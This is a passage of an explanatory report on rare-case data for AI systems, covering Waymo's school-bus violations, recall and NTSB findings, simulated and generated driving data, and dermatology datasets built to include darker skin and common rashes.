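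When explanation and path differed, the explanation was usually better. Wagner and colleagues converted the written actions into paths with a simple model of a car's movement, and this improved the average score for eight of the ten models. The other two, both Alpamayo models, produced paths that were better than their written plans. The conversion had an advantage because the researchers had adjusted it to expert drivers' paths in the dataset's training set, while the models had no training on the dataset. Some models also produced very poor paths. AutoVLA's were 22 metres from the expert's on average, so part of the improvement may come from replacing bad paths with ones that a car could plausibly follow.

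The researchers also prevented four of the driving models from using their reasoning. The average score rose slightly for three and fell slightly for the fourth, by at most 0.16 points. When the researchers made the Alpamayo models' explanations nonsensical, the paths got only moderately worse. These results are strong evidence that a good explanation does not cause a good path in the driving models tested. CODA-LM grades written driving advice, so it could give a high score to a model that would not drive as it advises.

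## Waymo and school buses in Austin: collecting data after a failure was found

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, a small stop sign on its side. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped until the signals end. In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly failed to do so. After the failures became known, Waymo changed its software and made special recordings of stopped school buses. Its published rules for finding rare scenes do not mention them.

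### An Atlanta video and the cameras on Austin's buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car approached a stopped school bus in Atlanta from a side street on the bus's right. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first. It then drove across the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. A local television station broadcast a video, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency had only one report, but Waymo's fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that there had been other incidents.

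Waymo said the lights and the stop sign were not visible from the car's position, TechCrunch reported in *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* (2025). Engineers use the term *occlusion* when an object, here the bus itself, hides something the car needs to detect.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had much more footage. In 2024 it had fitted all 519 of its buses with cameras to catch drivers who pass them illegally, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By 20 November 2025, the district had found 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Its lawyers listed them in a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). In one case, a student had just crossed in front of the Waymo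 car and was still in the road when the car drove past the bus.

The cameras on the school buses work as a trigger that does not depend on Waymo's software. If a Waymo car fails to recognise a stopped school bus, its own triggers may not save any data, but the camera on the bus still records the car going past.

### The cause Waymo gave

Waymo explained the failure in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company designs its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August 2025, it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users will do, and it had installed it widely by mid-September. The new software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as if it were blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

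On this account, the cars had detected the bus and begun to yield, but then wrongly decided to move again. More pictures of school buses would not necessarily correct that. Waymo instead changed the software to prioritize staying stopped for the flashing lights or stop arm over getting out of the way. It installed the update on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

The August release probably doesn't explain every violation. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, but Austin alone had counted 19 violations. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), schools in Atlanta reported six more since May, three months before the release.

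Waymo began rolling out its software updates on 5 November. The district complained in its letter that five of the 19 violations came after that date, when Waymo had written that the updates were in place. The latest of the 19 happened on 14 November, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, so the cars involved in those five may not have had the update yet. A violation on 1 December is stronger evidence of a remaining problem, because every car had been running the new software for two weeks by then. The district's police chief told FOX Business for *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas* that the bus had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute when the car passed.

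Waymo announced a recall on 5 December and filed it on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had already received the remedy, a software update. The district had demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road when children travel to and from school. Waymo declined, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

### Half a day with parked buses

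In early December, Waymo brought two cars to a district parking area, where they spent four hours with seven school buses from different manufacturers. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that he had offered the buses so that Waymo could test its software further. WIRED reported in March 2026 that Waymo had proposed the event, and that the cars collected data on the buses' amber and red lights at varying distances. Amber lights mean that a bus is about to stop, and red lights mean that other drivers must stop.

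Recording parked buses lets staff choose which lights are on and how far away the car is, so they know the correct label for every image. They can record several models of bus in one morning and repeat a view that did not come out well, without putting a child at risk. A car in ordinary traffic might take months to record the same combinations.

But however many images the cars saved, they show only seven buses in one place in one day's weather.

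A parked bus also leaves out much of what makes the real situation difficult:

- **Occlusion.** In a parking area, staff can give the car a clear view of the lights. In Atlanta, the car came from a side street, with the stop arm on the far side of the bus.
- **Traffic.** On a road with several lanes, other cars may hide the bus or drive past it illegally, and the car has to stay where it is.
- **A bus changing state.** A bus in service slows down with its amber lights on, stops, switches to red, extends the stop arm, withdraws it and drives off. The car has to respond correctly at each step, including when one signal has changed and another has not.
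- **Children.** They may run, turn back for something they dropped, or step out from in front of the bus, where an approaching car can't see them.

The defect in the recall filing involved this kind of interaction. The car misjudged whether it was blocking a bus whose driver wanted to move, and it has little chance to make that mistake around a parked bus that isn't about to leave. The Atlanta scene also fits Koopman's account of edge cases as new combinations of ordinary things, in this case a bus, a side street and children.

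Images of lights could still help with a different failure, in which the car cannot reliably detect whether a bus's signals are on. Recordings of parked buses would be most useful alongside recordings of buses on their routes. The district's footage of violations could supply some of the route recordings, although it shows the scene from the bus, not from the car's sensors.

Hafezizadeh said that Waymo had "another two or three violations" after the session. It is not public whether Waymo had used the collected data in training by January, so these violations do not show that the data were ineffective. Engineers would first have had to label the recordings, train a new version and test it. Even after its release, Waymo's August software took about four weeks to reach most of the cars.

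### Did the update reduce violations?

By mid-January 2026, the district's count had risen from 19 to 24, though Education Week (2026) reports 23. If all five additional violations happened after Waymo completed the update on 17 November, there were five in eight weeks, compared with about 12 at the earlier rate of 1.5 a week. That looks like a considerable improvement.

However, school buses don't run during the holidays. If three of the eight weeks were holidays, the expected number of violations falls to about eight. Even if the update had done nothing, random variation would produce five or fewer violations about one time in five, so the count is compatible with a large improvement or with none.

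A proper comparison also requires the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped bus. If the fleet in Austin had doubled over the winter, a constant number of violations would mean the rate had halved. On 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo for this number in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), but Waymo has not made it public.

### 12 January: the car asked, and a person answered "No"

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, has described one of the January violations in detail. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), uses video from 12 January.

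At about 7:55 in the morning, in clear weather, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise Waymo's cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind followed it. Six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

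The car had stopped correctly and sent the right question to a worker, who answered it incorrectly, so missing training data alone does not explain the error. Better recognition might have made the question unnecessary, but only if Waymo let the car act without asking. The NTSB has not described what the worker could see or how long they had to look, and it has not yet determined the probable cause.

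As this case shows, collecting more images may not be enough to fix a system that includes people. Waymo might also need to give its staff a clearer view or more time, or have the car check their answer against what its sensors show. A developer might also reuse remote workers' answers as training labels, since they come from people looking at difficult scenes. If so, this "No" would have trained the software to treat a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms as inactive. Comparing the answers with footage from the bus's own cameras would catch such mistakes.

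The NTSB is investigating other incidents in Austin, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. There is no public evidence that remote workers caused the other violations.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in December 2025 that the November update had improved performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers" (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses*, 2025). Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, but the recall filing includes no rates for human drivers or for Waymo's cars.

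The district now records a little over 7,000 illegal passes of school buses a year, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 before it began working with the company that supplies the cameras. Half a year's total would be about 3,500, and Waymo's 24 violations are about 0.7% of that. Waymo's cars did better than the average driver over the whole period only if they made up more than 0.7% of the vehicles that met stopped buses. This comparison includes the months before the update, so it isn't a direct test of Peña's claim.

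Waymo also stressed that the defect had caused no collisions. But Austin and Atlanta had reported only about 30 violations by mid-January, which is too few to show that collisions are rare. By the rule of three, 30 passes without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to about 10% per pass.

The evidence on Waymo's overall driving is much stronger. The company reports 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that its cars are safer. But these figures average over all kinds of driving, so they are weak evidence of how the cars behave around school buses.

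### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened RQ26006, a *recall query* into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, in which the agency examines whether a manufacturer's remedy was adequate. NHTSA wrote that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date on which Waymo said it had finished installing the update. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the public version of the filing lists eight citations from the Austin district but withholds the total as confidential.

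That majority is hard to reconcile with the published counts. Austin and Atlanta had reported 25 violations before the update was complete, and Austin had reported only five more by mid-January. If NHTSA counted all 25, it must know of at least 26 later ones for those to be the majority. It may have learned of incidents the districts did not publicise, or left out some of the early ones.

A majority also doesn't mean that the cars got worse. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, while the period after the update lasted almost a year. For example, if there were ten incidents in the first two months and 15 in the next 12 months, 60% would come after the update even though the monthly rate had fallen by three quarters. Still, Waymo meant its remedy to stop the behaviour, and continued incidents are a good reason to ask whether it did.

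Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Eight months without a citation would be encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays. Citations also miss some incidents. The earliest incident in Waymo's recall filing came from the company's own monitoring and led to no citation.

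NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents, and its query is not a finding that the update failed. Possible causes include the original defect, failures to recognise a bus's signals and wrong answers from remote staff. Each would need a different repair, and new training images would directly address only the recognition failures.

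## Simulated driving: generating rare cases instead of recording them

In Austin, Waymo could record parked school buses, but it could not have children run out from behind them. A simulator can add the children, the traffic and the changing lights. A fleet may have to make millions of trips before it records a very rare event, but a developer who can describe the event can generate thousands of versions of it, with known labels and without endangering anyone. The simulated scene can also respond to the car, so the developer can test whether braking earlier would have prevented a crash.

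Developers can edit a recorded scene, change how another road user behaves, or have a model generate everything the car's sensors would pick up.

### ExceptionDrive: editing hazards into recorded scenes

Editing a recorded drive keeps the real street, light and traffic and changes one thing. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026), for example, reproduces a recorded drive and makes an ordinary car overtake and then stop.

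*ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun et al., 2026) uses image editing to build a test for driving models. Its 21 tasks cover hazards such as people emerging suddenly, blocked lanes and damaged road surfaces. A vision-language model compared each task with 850 scenes from nuScenes and judged 3,446 of the 17,850 pairs suitable. An image editor then inserted the hazard into the relevant camera views. A review, done mostly by a vision-language model, left 3,181 edited scenes. The researchers inspected 168 of these and accepted 163, which suggests that 1% to 7% of the whole set is faulty.

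Each case is counterfactual, showing what a real scene would have looked like with a hazard in it. The recorded driver's path may run through the hazard, so it can't serve as the correct answer. Luo and colleagues instead marked a region around each hazard and measured how far the planned path stayed from it. A plan scores min(d / d_safe, 1), where d is the smallest distance between the car and the region, and d_safe is the required distance. A plan that enters the region scores zero.

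Seven driving models had average scores between 4.9% and 21.0%, and their paths entered the hazard region in 78% to 92% of cases. ST-P3, a model from 2022, scored best.

These are poor results, but they lack some useful baselines. Luo and colleagues report that the paths moved by 1.25 to 2.20 metres on average, but not how often the paths crossed the same regions before the edit, which would show how much the models avoided the hazards. The models also received the original driving history, from a driver who had seen no hazard and had no reason to slow down. A person taking over at that moment might fail some of the cases too, and there is no human score for comparison. There is also no control with harmless edits, like the one in Fishyscapes, so some of the movement may be a reaction to traces of editing.

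### RCG: using crash footage to choose dangerous behaviour

ExceptionDrive tests a planned path without simulating what happens next, whereas RCG (Stoler and colleagues, July 2025) works with moving vehicles. It takes a recorded traffic scene and gives one other vehicle, the "adversary", a new path that endangers the car being trained. Two earlier methods, CAT and SEAL, choose this path with hand-written scores that favour near-collisions or harsh evasive manoeuvres. Stoler and colleagues report that these adversaries tend to be unrealistically aggressive. RCG replaces those scores with a measure of how closely a path resembles real unsafe behaviour.

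The researchers first trained a network on Waymo's recordings of ordinary traffic to summarise each road user's path as a list of numbers. Software labelled each path safe, neutral or unsafe by comparing the recorded danger with the estimated danger had that road user stayed in its lane at the same speed. Training moved the summaries of similarly labelled paths closer together and the others further apart.

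The researchers then turned to about 1,000 surveillance videos of accidents. They excluded unclear videos, unavoidable collisions and recordings that started too late, which left about 144 crashes. Software estimated the paths of 385 road users in them, and people labelled what each one had done. The researchers used these examples to adjust the network.

RCG generates a dangerous scene by choosing from 32 paths that a separate prediction model proposes for the adversary. It keeps the six that come closest to the paths the car took in up to five earlier attempts at the scene, then picks the one whose summary is closest to the summaries of known unsafe behaviours. The crash footage influences this choice, but the paths come from a model of ordinary driving, so RCG can't select a kind of mistake that none of the 32 contains.

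Stoler and colleagues trained simulated drivers on 400 scenes and tested them on 200 others, 100 ordinary and 100 harder. They also tested the drivers on five altered versions of the set of ordinary scenes. The table gives averages over all seven tests and four training runs.

| Training method | Success | Crashed | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 36.1% | 39.0% | 24.9% |
| CAT | 36.8% | 28.5% | 34.7% |
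| CAT with RCG | 40.4% | 28.6% | 31.0% |
| SEAL | 39.8% | 31.3% | 28.9% |
| SEAL with RCG | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% |

The paper's reported 9.2% improvement in success is relative. The absolute gains are 3.6 percentage points over CAT and 3.0 over SEAL. Crash rates hardly changed, and most of the improvement came from drivers staying on the road more often. On unaltered scenes, adding RCG to SEAL left success at 36.5% in the harder set and raised it from 54.5% to 55.5% in the ordinary set, a gain well within the variation between training runs. Even the best simulated driver failed almost half of the ordinary scenes, so the results may not carry over to a much better system.

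There is better evidence that the crash footage itself was useful. Without it, the version of RCG built on SEAL succeeded in 38.4% of tests, slightly less often than SEAL alone. Adding just 144 crashes raised the success rate to 42.8%.

### Waymo's world model

A *world model* is a network that generates what happens next in a scene, including how the scene responds to actions. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo announced one on 6 February 2026, built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. Genie 3 learned from a large and varied collection of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images.

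Waymo (2026) describes three ways to control the simulation. Engineers can change the car's actions, rearrange the road and other road users, or describe the weather or a whole scene in words. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded street with floating furniture and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur.

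Waymo claims that the model can generate "virtually any scene", including situations its fleet has never observed. It also claims that the model stays realistic when the simulated car leaves the recorded route, where methods that reconstruct a scene from recordings break down. It supports both claims with example videos but no measurements. Waymo says a more efficient version of the model needs dramatically less computation, but doesn't say how much less. The only figures it gives are for miles driven, with nearly 200 million driverless miles on real roads and "billions" in simulation. Waymo may have measured the model's realism and its effect on the cars' driving internally, but the announcement doesn't include those results.

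### Can a model generate what nobody has thought of?

Waymo's model can generate an elephant on request, but someone has to think of the elephant first. ExceptionDrive has the same limitation, since its hazards come from a list of 21 tasks. In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues had one vision-language model use that list to write warnings about each scene for another model. With the warnings, the other model chose an acceptable driving strategy in 70.7% of cases, up from 51.9%. But every hazard in the test was on the list, so the experiment does not show whether such warnings help with hazards that are not on it.

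The best reply to this objection is that a model trained on broad video can produce combinations that its developers never listed. This is plausible for edge cases made of familiar parts, such as Koopman's road worker with a movable stop sign. A program could combine people, objects, streets and weather at random, and the world model could fill in how they look and move. Readers can't tell from Waymo's examples whether this happens, because the company does not publish the prompts, and its engineers may have asked for the floating furniture as well as the flood.

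Random generation also requires a way to recognise failures. Software can easily detect a collision, but it can detect that a car has illegally passed a school bus only if someone has written a rule to check for it. Waymo's simulations did not stop the August 2025 software from reaching its cars, even though a stopped school bus is a well-known hazard. The new world model may not have been in use by then.

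Developers can rely less on lists of rare cases by letting the driving model's failures guide the search. *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training* (2026) describes a system that chooses generated training scenes this way. It beat unguided mixing of real and generated scenes on a real-world benchmark while using fewer generated scenes. Searching this way can reveal weaknesses nobody predicted, but only in scenes the generator can produce.

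Applied to generated scenes, the Good-Turing estimate would give the probability of scenes the generator has not yet produced. It would not show how much is still missing from the data, because what happens on real roads may differ greatly from what the generator produces.

The reply is therefore reasonable but largely untested. To test it, a developer could freeze a world model, sample many scenes without naming particular hazards, and wait a year. The developer could then measure how well the model covers unknown unknowns by counting what share of the newly reported kinds of incident were already in the sample.

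### The gap between simulation and reality

A model trained in simulation can learn features that are absent from real sensor data. In *WorkIng*, Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for motorway roadworks. They recorded 32 kilometres of driving in Germany and built similar scenes in CARLA, a simulator with hand-made 3D objects. They scored object detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding objects without false detections.

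A lidar detector trained in CARLA scored 0.97 on simulated scenes but 0.13 on real daytime ones. The same type of detector trained on the real recordings scored 0.76. A camera detector's score fell from 0.56 in simulation to 0.01 on real daytime scenes, compared with 0.37 for one trained on real data. Differences in road layout and traffic probably explain part of the drop, but scores in simulation did not reliably predict performance on the road.

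Learned world models may produce more realistic video than CARLA, but developers still have to check it. *M4World* (2026) describes a world model whose developers used a vision-language model to judge its videos. The judge found the requested type of object in 90.6% of checks, compared with 95.4% for real videos. But when the developers had also supplied a picture of the object, the judge matched the generated object to the picture in only 62.7% of checks, compared with 87.0% for real videos. The judge is also unreliable, confirming the labelled weather in only 76.7% of checks on real videos.

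Researchers can assess simulated behaviour by comparing vehicles' movements with recordings. In RCG's tests, a measure of the difference between the adversaries' accelerations and those of recorded vehicles fell from 0.160 with SEAL alone to 0.117 with RCG added. But the recordings mostly show ordinary driving, so even a perfectly realistic emergency would differ from them.

Simulated sensor data is hardest to check for events that nobody has recorded. Waymo's model produces lidar data for a tornado, but a convincing picture does not show that a real tornado would reflect laser beams the same way. As a partial check, engineers could withhold all recordings of a rare object, such as a horse, from the model's training, then have the model generate horses and compare the results with the real recordings.

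### Training on recorded, generated and combined data

In the most direct comparison, Xie and colleagues trained versions of two path-planning models, UniAD and VAD, on real roadworks, simulated roadworks or both, then tested every version on real recordings. The table shows the percentage of frames in which the planned path hit an obstacle, averaged over plans for the next 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds.

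| Model and test | Real only | Generated only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, day | 2.14% | 6.98% | 1.17% |
| UniAD, night | 2.19% | 5.51% | 1.65% |
| VAD, day | 1.87% | 6.78% | 1.09% |
| VAD, night | 2.16% | 5.82% | 1.78% |

Generated data alone led to 2.5 to 3.6 times as many collisions as real data. Adding generated data to real data reduced collisions by 18% to 45%. Both results hold in all four rows, which is good evidence that simulation works better as a supplement to real data than as a replacement.

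However, all the real recordings come from one construction site 6 to 7 kilometres long. The researchers split the day and night recordings into 50 pieces each and used about a tenth for testing, so the daytime test covers only about 2 kilometres. Models trained on the real data had an advantage over those trained only in simulation, because their training data came from other parts of the same site. The planners never controlled a car in these tests. Roadworks are a common and well-known hazard, so the experiment does not show what simulation adds for events that a fleet hardly ever records.

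*M4World* includes a much rarer case, a truck carrying trees whose branches hide almost all of it from behind. Hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings yielded fewer than five clips of such trucks. The researchers adapted their world model using a few rare clips and generated 500 new ones. A detector trained on 50,000 real clips found 1.0% of the tree trucks in a test set. With the generated clips added to its training data, it found 69.7%, and its score on ordinary objects stayed almost the same (66.7% and 66.8%).

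This is a huge gain, but the test set has only 99 labelled boxes, of which the detector found one before and 69 after. If the boxes come from real recordings, they can show only a handful of trucks, perhaps the same ones that the makers used to adapt the generator. The makers also had to find the truck before they could generate it, and they did not report what happens if the detector instead trains many times on the few real clips.

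Generation can also fill in missing parts of a real rare event. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLongTail*, took front-camera recordings of rare events and generated the side views that a driving model needs. They tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1 on 53 rare events in a simulator built from real recordings, with scores up to 1:

| Additional training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.534 |
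| 10,000 randomly chosen recordings | 0.716 |
| The same, plus rare events with real side views | 0.764 |
| The same, plus rare events with generated side views | 0.748 |

The generated side views were almost as useful as real ones, which could let developers use the many dashcam videos of unusual events. But the randomly chosen recordings provided most of the improvement. Adding rare scenes from Waymo's dataset, again with generated side views, raised the score for unusual vehicles from 0.717 to 0.765 but lowered it for complex intersections from 0.747 to 0.699.

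Other experiments used ordinary test sets. In *RoboTron-Sim* (2025), a model trained on simulated hard cases plus about 20% of the real training data matched one trained on the full real dataset when tested on nuScenes. In *Drive&Gen* (2025), training a planner on a million generated videos before real ones reduced its error at five seconds by about 3%, from 0.7548 with real videos alone to 0.7333. These results suggest that generated data can reduce the amount of real data a developer needs, but they do not measure performance on rare events.

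None of these experiments compares real, generated and combined training data for a very rare event and then tests on new real examples of it. Such a test is difficult because real examples are scarce. A developer with four clips of tree trucks has to choose between using them to adapt a generator and using them to test the result.

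## Skin images: adding the patients that clinic datasets left out

In dermatology, researchers have tested the same AI models before and after training them on patients whom earlier datasets mostly lacked. Many of these models classify photographs of skin lesions, such as moles and lumps, as benign or malignant. If a model flags a harmless mole, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If it labels a cancer benign, treatment may start too late, and nobody may notice the mistake for a long time because doctors seldom biopsy lesions that look benign. *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) adds that doctors already tend to diagnose skin cancer later in patients with darker skin, who are more likely to die of it as a result.

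### How the older collections became narrow

Researchers usually describe skin colour with the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (always burns in the sun, never tans) to type VI (never burns). The best-known public archives consist mostly of images of moles and tumours on light skin. Doctors took these images through a dermatoscope, a magnifier held against the skin, while checking for cancer. The archives contain few or no images of eczema or ringworm, and few of rare tumours.

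Test sets had the same gaps. According to *Towards Realization of Augmented Intelligence in Dermatology* (2021), the validation data for one earlier system contained less than 3% type V skin and only one case of type VI, far too little to reveal a failure. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a similar problem with diseases. The best algorithm in a 2019 competition had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 82.0% on familiar data, but 58.8% on data chosen to reflect the variety in clinics. Diagnoses missing from the training set were especially hard.

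*A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) compared 1.1 million images from 29 public datasets with the population of dermatology patients worldwide. Skin types V and VI, the darkest, make up 5.8% of the images but 43.8% of patients. Children make up 3.0% of the images but 31.2% of patients. Few images were labelled with a skin type, so a model estimated the skin type for nearly all of them.

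Larger archives have not closed these gaps. Datasets released between 2017 and 2025 added more than a million images, but apart from a spike in 2024, the new images differed from the older ones hardly more than a random resample of the older ones would have. Gröger and colleagues also searched for holes, nearly empty regions surrounded by existing images, and found one among nail diseases. This method can suggest missing kinds of images that nobody had listed, but it cannot suggest a disease that no existing image resembles.

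### Diverse Dermatology Images: 656 photographs confirmed by biopsy

Daneshjou and colleagues built Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) from records at Stanford's clinics, where staff photograph every lesion before a biopsy, usually with a phone. They searched records from 2010 to 2020 for Black, Hispanic and Latino patients who had had a biopsy. For each lesion on type V or VI skin, they looked for one with the same diagnosis on type I or II skin. The two patients had to be the same sex, within ten years of each other in age, and diagnosed within the same three-year period so that the cameras were comparable. If they found no exact match, they used a lesion with a similar diagnosis to keep the ratio of malignant to benign lesions the same.

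Two specialists checked the diagnoses against the laboratory results. After the researchers removed 13 poor photographs, 656 remained: 208 of light skin (49 malignant), 207 of dark skin (48 malignant) and 241 of skin types III and IV (74 malignant). The researchers had not matched this last group.

The researchers tested three systems. ModelDerm was available online, and they trained the other two. They based DeepDerm on an earlier, well-known system and trained the third on HAM10000, an archive of 10,015 dermatoscope images. Three dermatologists also judged the photographs.

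The main measure was the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC). A model gives each lesion a score, and developers choose a cutoff above which a lesion counts as malignant. For every possible cutoff, the ROC curve plots the share of cancers flagged (the *sensitivity*) against the share of benign lesions flagged. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen benign lesion. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scores. DDI has 171 cancers and 485 benign lesions, which make 82,935 pairs of one cancer and one benign lesion, so a model with an AUC of 0.65 ranks about 54,000 pairs correctly.

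The study appeared in *Science Advances* in August 2022. Its preprint gives these results:

| | AUC, original test | AUC, all of DDI | AUC, light skin | AUC, dark skin | Cancers found, light skin | Cancers found, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 41% | 12% |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 69% | 23% |
| HAM10000 model | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 2% | 6% |
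| Three dermatologists | – | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 84% | 40% |

All three systems did much worse than on their original tests, and DeepDerm's ranking of images of dark skin was no better than chance. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), a shorter account of the study, notes that DeepDerm's training data included images from the same sites, so a change of hospital explains less of its drop. The HAM10000 model had the highest AUC of the three but missed almost every cancer, because the cutoff set on its original data classified nearly every DDI image as benign. An acceptable AUC therefore does not make a system safe, since each patient's result depends on a single cutoff.

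### Skin tone and rare disease together

The two matched groups still differed in their kinds of cancer. Common kinds such as melanoma made up 42 of the 49 cancers on light skin but only 16 of the 48 on dark skin. The other 32 on dark skin were less common diseases such as mycosis fungoides, a lymphoma of the skin. Some of the gap between skin tones may therefore come from unfamiliar diseases.

When Daneshjou and colleagues removed the uncommon diseases, ModelDerm's AUC was about the same on light and dark skin (0.68 and 0.70), but the gap remained for DeepDerm (0.64 and 0.55) and the HAM10000 model (0.75 and 0.62). If the mix of common and uncommon cancers on dark skin had been the same as on light skin, ModelDerm would have found about 22% of the dark-skin cancers instead of 12%, and DeepDerm about 30% instead of 23%, based on detection rates for each kind. Both are still far below the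 41% and 69% on light skin, so rare diseases probably explain only part of the gap. These estimates are rough because there were only 16 common cancers on dark skin.

### What fine-tuning changed

The researchers then fine-tuned the two models whose weights they had. They trained on 60% of DDI, used 20% to choose the best version and tested on the remaining 20%. They repeated this with 20 random splits and averaged the results.

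| | Light skin, before | Light skin, after | Dark skin, before | Dark skin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| HAM10000 model | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

The gap closed, and performance on light skin improved too. This took only about 400 training images, far fewer than the archives contain. On dark skin, both models also did better than the dermatologists' 0.62, although those dermatologists saw only a photograph, not the patient.

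The models could have improved partly by adapting to Stanford's phone pictures, because the training and test photographs came from the same clinics. The HAM10000 model in particular had previously trained only on dermatoscope images. But adapting to the pictures should have helped about as much on light skin as on dark, and this model's AUC rose by 0.02 on light skin and 0.20 on dark. Fine-tuning a control group of models only on DDI's light-skin images would have shown more directly how much the new patients contributed.

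Daneshjou and colleagues also tried to fix DeepDerm without new images, using three training methods designed to even out performance between groups. The model's AUC on dark skin stayed between 0.45 and 0.50. This suggests that the old images lacked the necessary information, but the methods grouped images by source rather than skin tone, so the experiment did not fully test whether the old images were sufficient.

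Each test set contained only about ten cancers on dark skin, and the researchers reported the AUC after fine-tuning, not the number of cancers missed at a fixed cutoff. The result is good evidence that fine-tuning on a small set can repair a model's ranking on similar patients at the same hospital, but it does not show how many missed cancers this would prevent elsewhere.

### SCIN: recruiting contributors through search advertisements

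People whose rash clears up within a week may never visit a clinic. *Creating an Empirical Dermatology Dataset Through Crowdsourcing With Web Search Advertisements* (Ward, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers from Google and Stanford advertised on Google to reach them. From March to November 2023, American adults who searched on their phones for terms such as "rash pictures" could see an invitation to contribute photographs. The researchers named the resulting dataset the Skin Condition Image Network (SCIN).

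The preprint *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads* (2024) describes the filtering. About 657,000 ad views led to 90,445 clicks and 5,749 submissions. Staff covered faces, tattoos and other identifying details, and rejected 118 submissions that were spam or showed no skin condition. Software found 267 duplicates. Another 331 submissions failed image safety checks, which included automatic filters for pictures that might show children or pornography. Removing all of these left 5,033 submissions with 10,408 images.

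The labels were less certain than DDI's. Ten dermatologists shared the labeling, and each could list several possible diagnoses with a confidence score from 1 to 5. Three of them reviewed each of the first 750 submissions that came with information about the patient and symptoms, but only one reviewed each of the rest, which made up most of the contributions. The preprint doesn't report how often the reviewers disagreed, but according to *SCIN* (Rao, 2024), the dataset includes the individual labels, so other researchers could calculate this for the early submissions.

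The evidence is better on how often the dermatologists could offer a diagnosis at all. They did so for 93% of contributions that had ten answers from the contributor and three reviewers, and for 59% of those with no answers and one reviewer. Because the groups differed in both answers and reviewers, the comparison can't separate the two effects. Image sharpness had almost no relation to the dermatologists' confidence.

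### What the advertisements added

The contributed conditions differed greatly from those in clinic archives. Of the 2,835 contributions that Ward and colleagues could classify, 89% showed allergic, infectious or inflammatory conditions. Infections made up 22% of SCIN, less than 2% of DDI and none of HAM10000. More than half of the contributors who gave a date had noticed the problem within the past week. Chronic and rare conditions remained scarce, partly because people who already have a diagnosis search for different things.

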